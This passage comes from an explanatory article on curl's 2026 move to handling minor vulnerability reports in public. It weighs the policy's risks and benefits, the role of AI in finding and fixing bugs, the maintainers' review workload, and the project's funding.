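He hopes it will spread the work among more people, though he doesn't claim that it makes any single report less work. Outsiders can help judge a report, write the fix and advisory, and trace when the bug entered the code. They can also look for related bugs before a release, which might prevent some of the reports that now follow each announcement. Operating system makers can prepare their updates earlier.

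Josh Bressers, who writes about open source security, defended the policy in *Dear Open Source Developers* (2026) the day after it took effect. To keep flaws secret until the fixes are out, he writes, maintainers have to remember who knows what about each one. They can't ask the wider community to review or test a fix, or put it in the public code, where the automatic tests run. He thinks most leaks happen because somebody forgets one of the many steps. He argues that keeping every dull flaw secret made sense when the world had a few hundred a year, but it now has a few hundred CVEs a day.

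Some of these savings don't apply to curl. Its maintainers had already been putting fixes for minor flaws into the public code without mentioning security, so those fixes already went through the normal tests. The new policy mainly makes public the earlier stage, when people are still working out what the problem is.

This also helps attackers. They previously had to notice that an innocent-looking change fixed a vulnerability, but now they can read a full description, often with a working reproducer, before any fix exists. Stenberg concedes that this gives "bad people a slightly longer window of opportunity" and says he sees no way to avoid it. He argues that these flaws aren't terrible and that outsiders' help is worth the risk.

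Better AI strengthens the case both for and against handling flaws in public. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn publicly available clues about a flaw into a working exploit. If so, leaving fixes unmarked in curl's public code did little to hide the flaws from attackers with good tools, and the project loses less by being open. But a complete report would help those attackers more than clues do. Madhavapeddy concludes that projects need to patch and release faster. Handling flaws in public may get curl its patches sooner, but the project still releases only every eight weeks, and users are exposed until they install the new version.

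The delay is partly deliberate. Anyone can look up a flaw on GitHub as soon as the team assigns it a CVE number, but Stenberg explains that the project sends the details to the CVE database only on release day, which is when security scanners and other tools pick it up. So for several weeks, an attacker who follows curl's GitHub pages knows more than a company that relies on its scanner. This hardly matters for most LOW flaws, but a company that uses one of the rare options involved has more reason to worry and may not know that it should be watching GitHub.

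Several people also warned Stenberg that someone might publish a HIGH-severity flaw thinking it was minor. He thinks the risk is low, because researchers almost never understate their findings and the same mistake was possible under the old rules.

Bressers grants that a critical flaw left in a public tracker for months might help attackers, but he thinks people should first ask what helps the developers, who have limited time and face a seemingly endless supply of reports. He expects a different problem from the new openness. Companies will see the unfixed flaws and demand immediate repairs so that they can pass an audit, even though the US cybersecurity agency CISA now recommends patching according to risk. He thinks maintainers may refuse, because open source licences offer no guarantees. He says these predictions are speculation.

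In his emails from the first six weeks, Stenberg mentions no attack that used one of the public reports. This is only weak evidence that the policy is safe, since he would rarely hear about an attack on a company that uses libcurl.

Ignoring the "slop", the simpler suggestion from opponents of AI, would leave real flaws unfixed. Stenberg adds that the maintainers who sell support have contracts to honour. Their customers chose them for curl's record, which the project would lose if it stopped fixing known flaws.

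### More helpers, and more to review

Stenberg reported that by 21 November the project had merged code from over 200 people in 2026. Only fourteen people had contributed at least ten commits each, and five of them were newcomers. The public reports gave newcomers problems to work on, and volunteers were picking them up and submitting fixes. Handling reports in public also made it easier to reclassify a supposed vulnerability as an ordinary bug, because the report was already in the right place for one.

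Many of the newcomers evidently use AI. In December Stenberg attributed much of the increase to AI tools, which give people the help and confidence they need. Other people were using similar tools to find the bugs, so by then AI was involved in both the reports and the repairs.

The maintainers still have to check the repairs. They review every contribution by hand, with AI review tools as an extra check. Stenberg now spends more of his time on this than he used to, which he considers worthwhile because it expands the group of developers. But in October he complained that many people pasted in long AI-written explanations instead of talking to the team, and he suspected that some didn't understand the change their AI agent had made. The team limits each contributor to two open pull requests, whether or not they use AI, because it wants to get each change right before the same person sends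 more.

The newcomers will need time to spread the load. In July, Stenberg calculated that four people had written 70% of the commits in curl's history. The security team's duties, such as deciding what counts as a vulnerability, also remain with its six members, though others can now comment.

On 18 November, eleven bugs from the first batch found by Anthropic's scanner were still unfixed, and in December the team had to postpone the second batch.

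### Who pays

In May Stenberg asked companies that use curl in their products to buy support contracts, so that the project could pay more developers to share the work. He did not expect much to change. curl has no parent company or umbrella organisation, so its maintainers can make their own decisions but are short of resources. He wrote that he was jealous of projects that had shipped a horrible bug, because some of them had then received enough money to hire several full-time engineers.

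Sponsors contribute smaller sums. In June Stenberg thanked two new sponsors, the web company Automattic and the AI code review firm CodeRabbit, for 1,000 dollars a month each. Together that is 24,000 dollars a year, which wouldn't pay for a full-time developer. The project uses donations for things like developer conferences, infrastructure and hardware.

No company signed up for a support contract in response to the July break, even though a contract was the only way to get a vulnerability handled that month. Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried. That may be true of some, but they had only seven weeks between the announcement and the end of the break, and large companies can take longer than that to approve a contract.

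Others may not know how they depend on curl. In August, IT staff at a huge US power infrastructure company asked Stenberg to update a copy of libcurl that their security scanner had flagged on a Windows machine. He recounts on the page *curl 8.23.0* that he had to decline because some application had put the file there, and only that application's maker could safely replace it. The company first had to find out which application it was.
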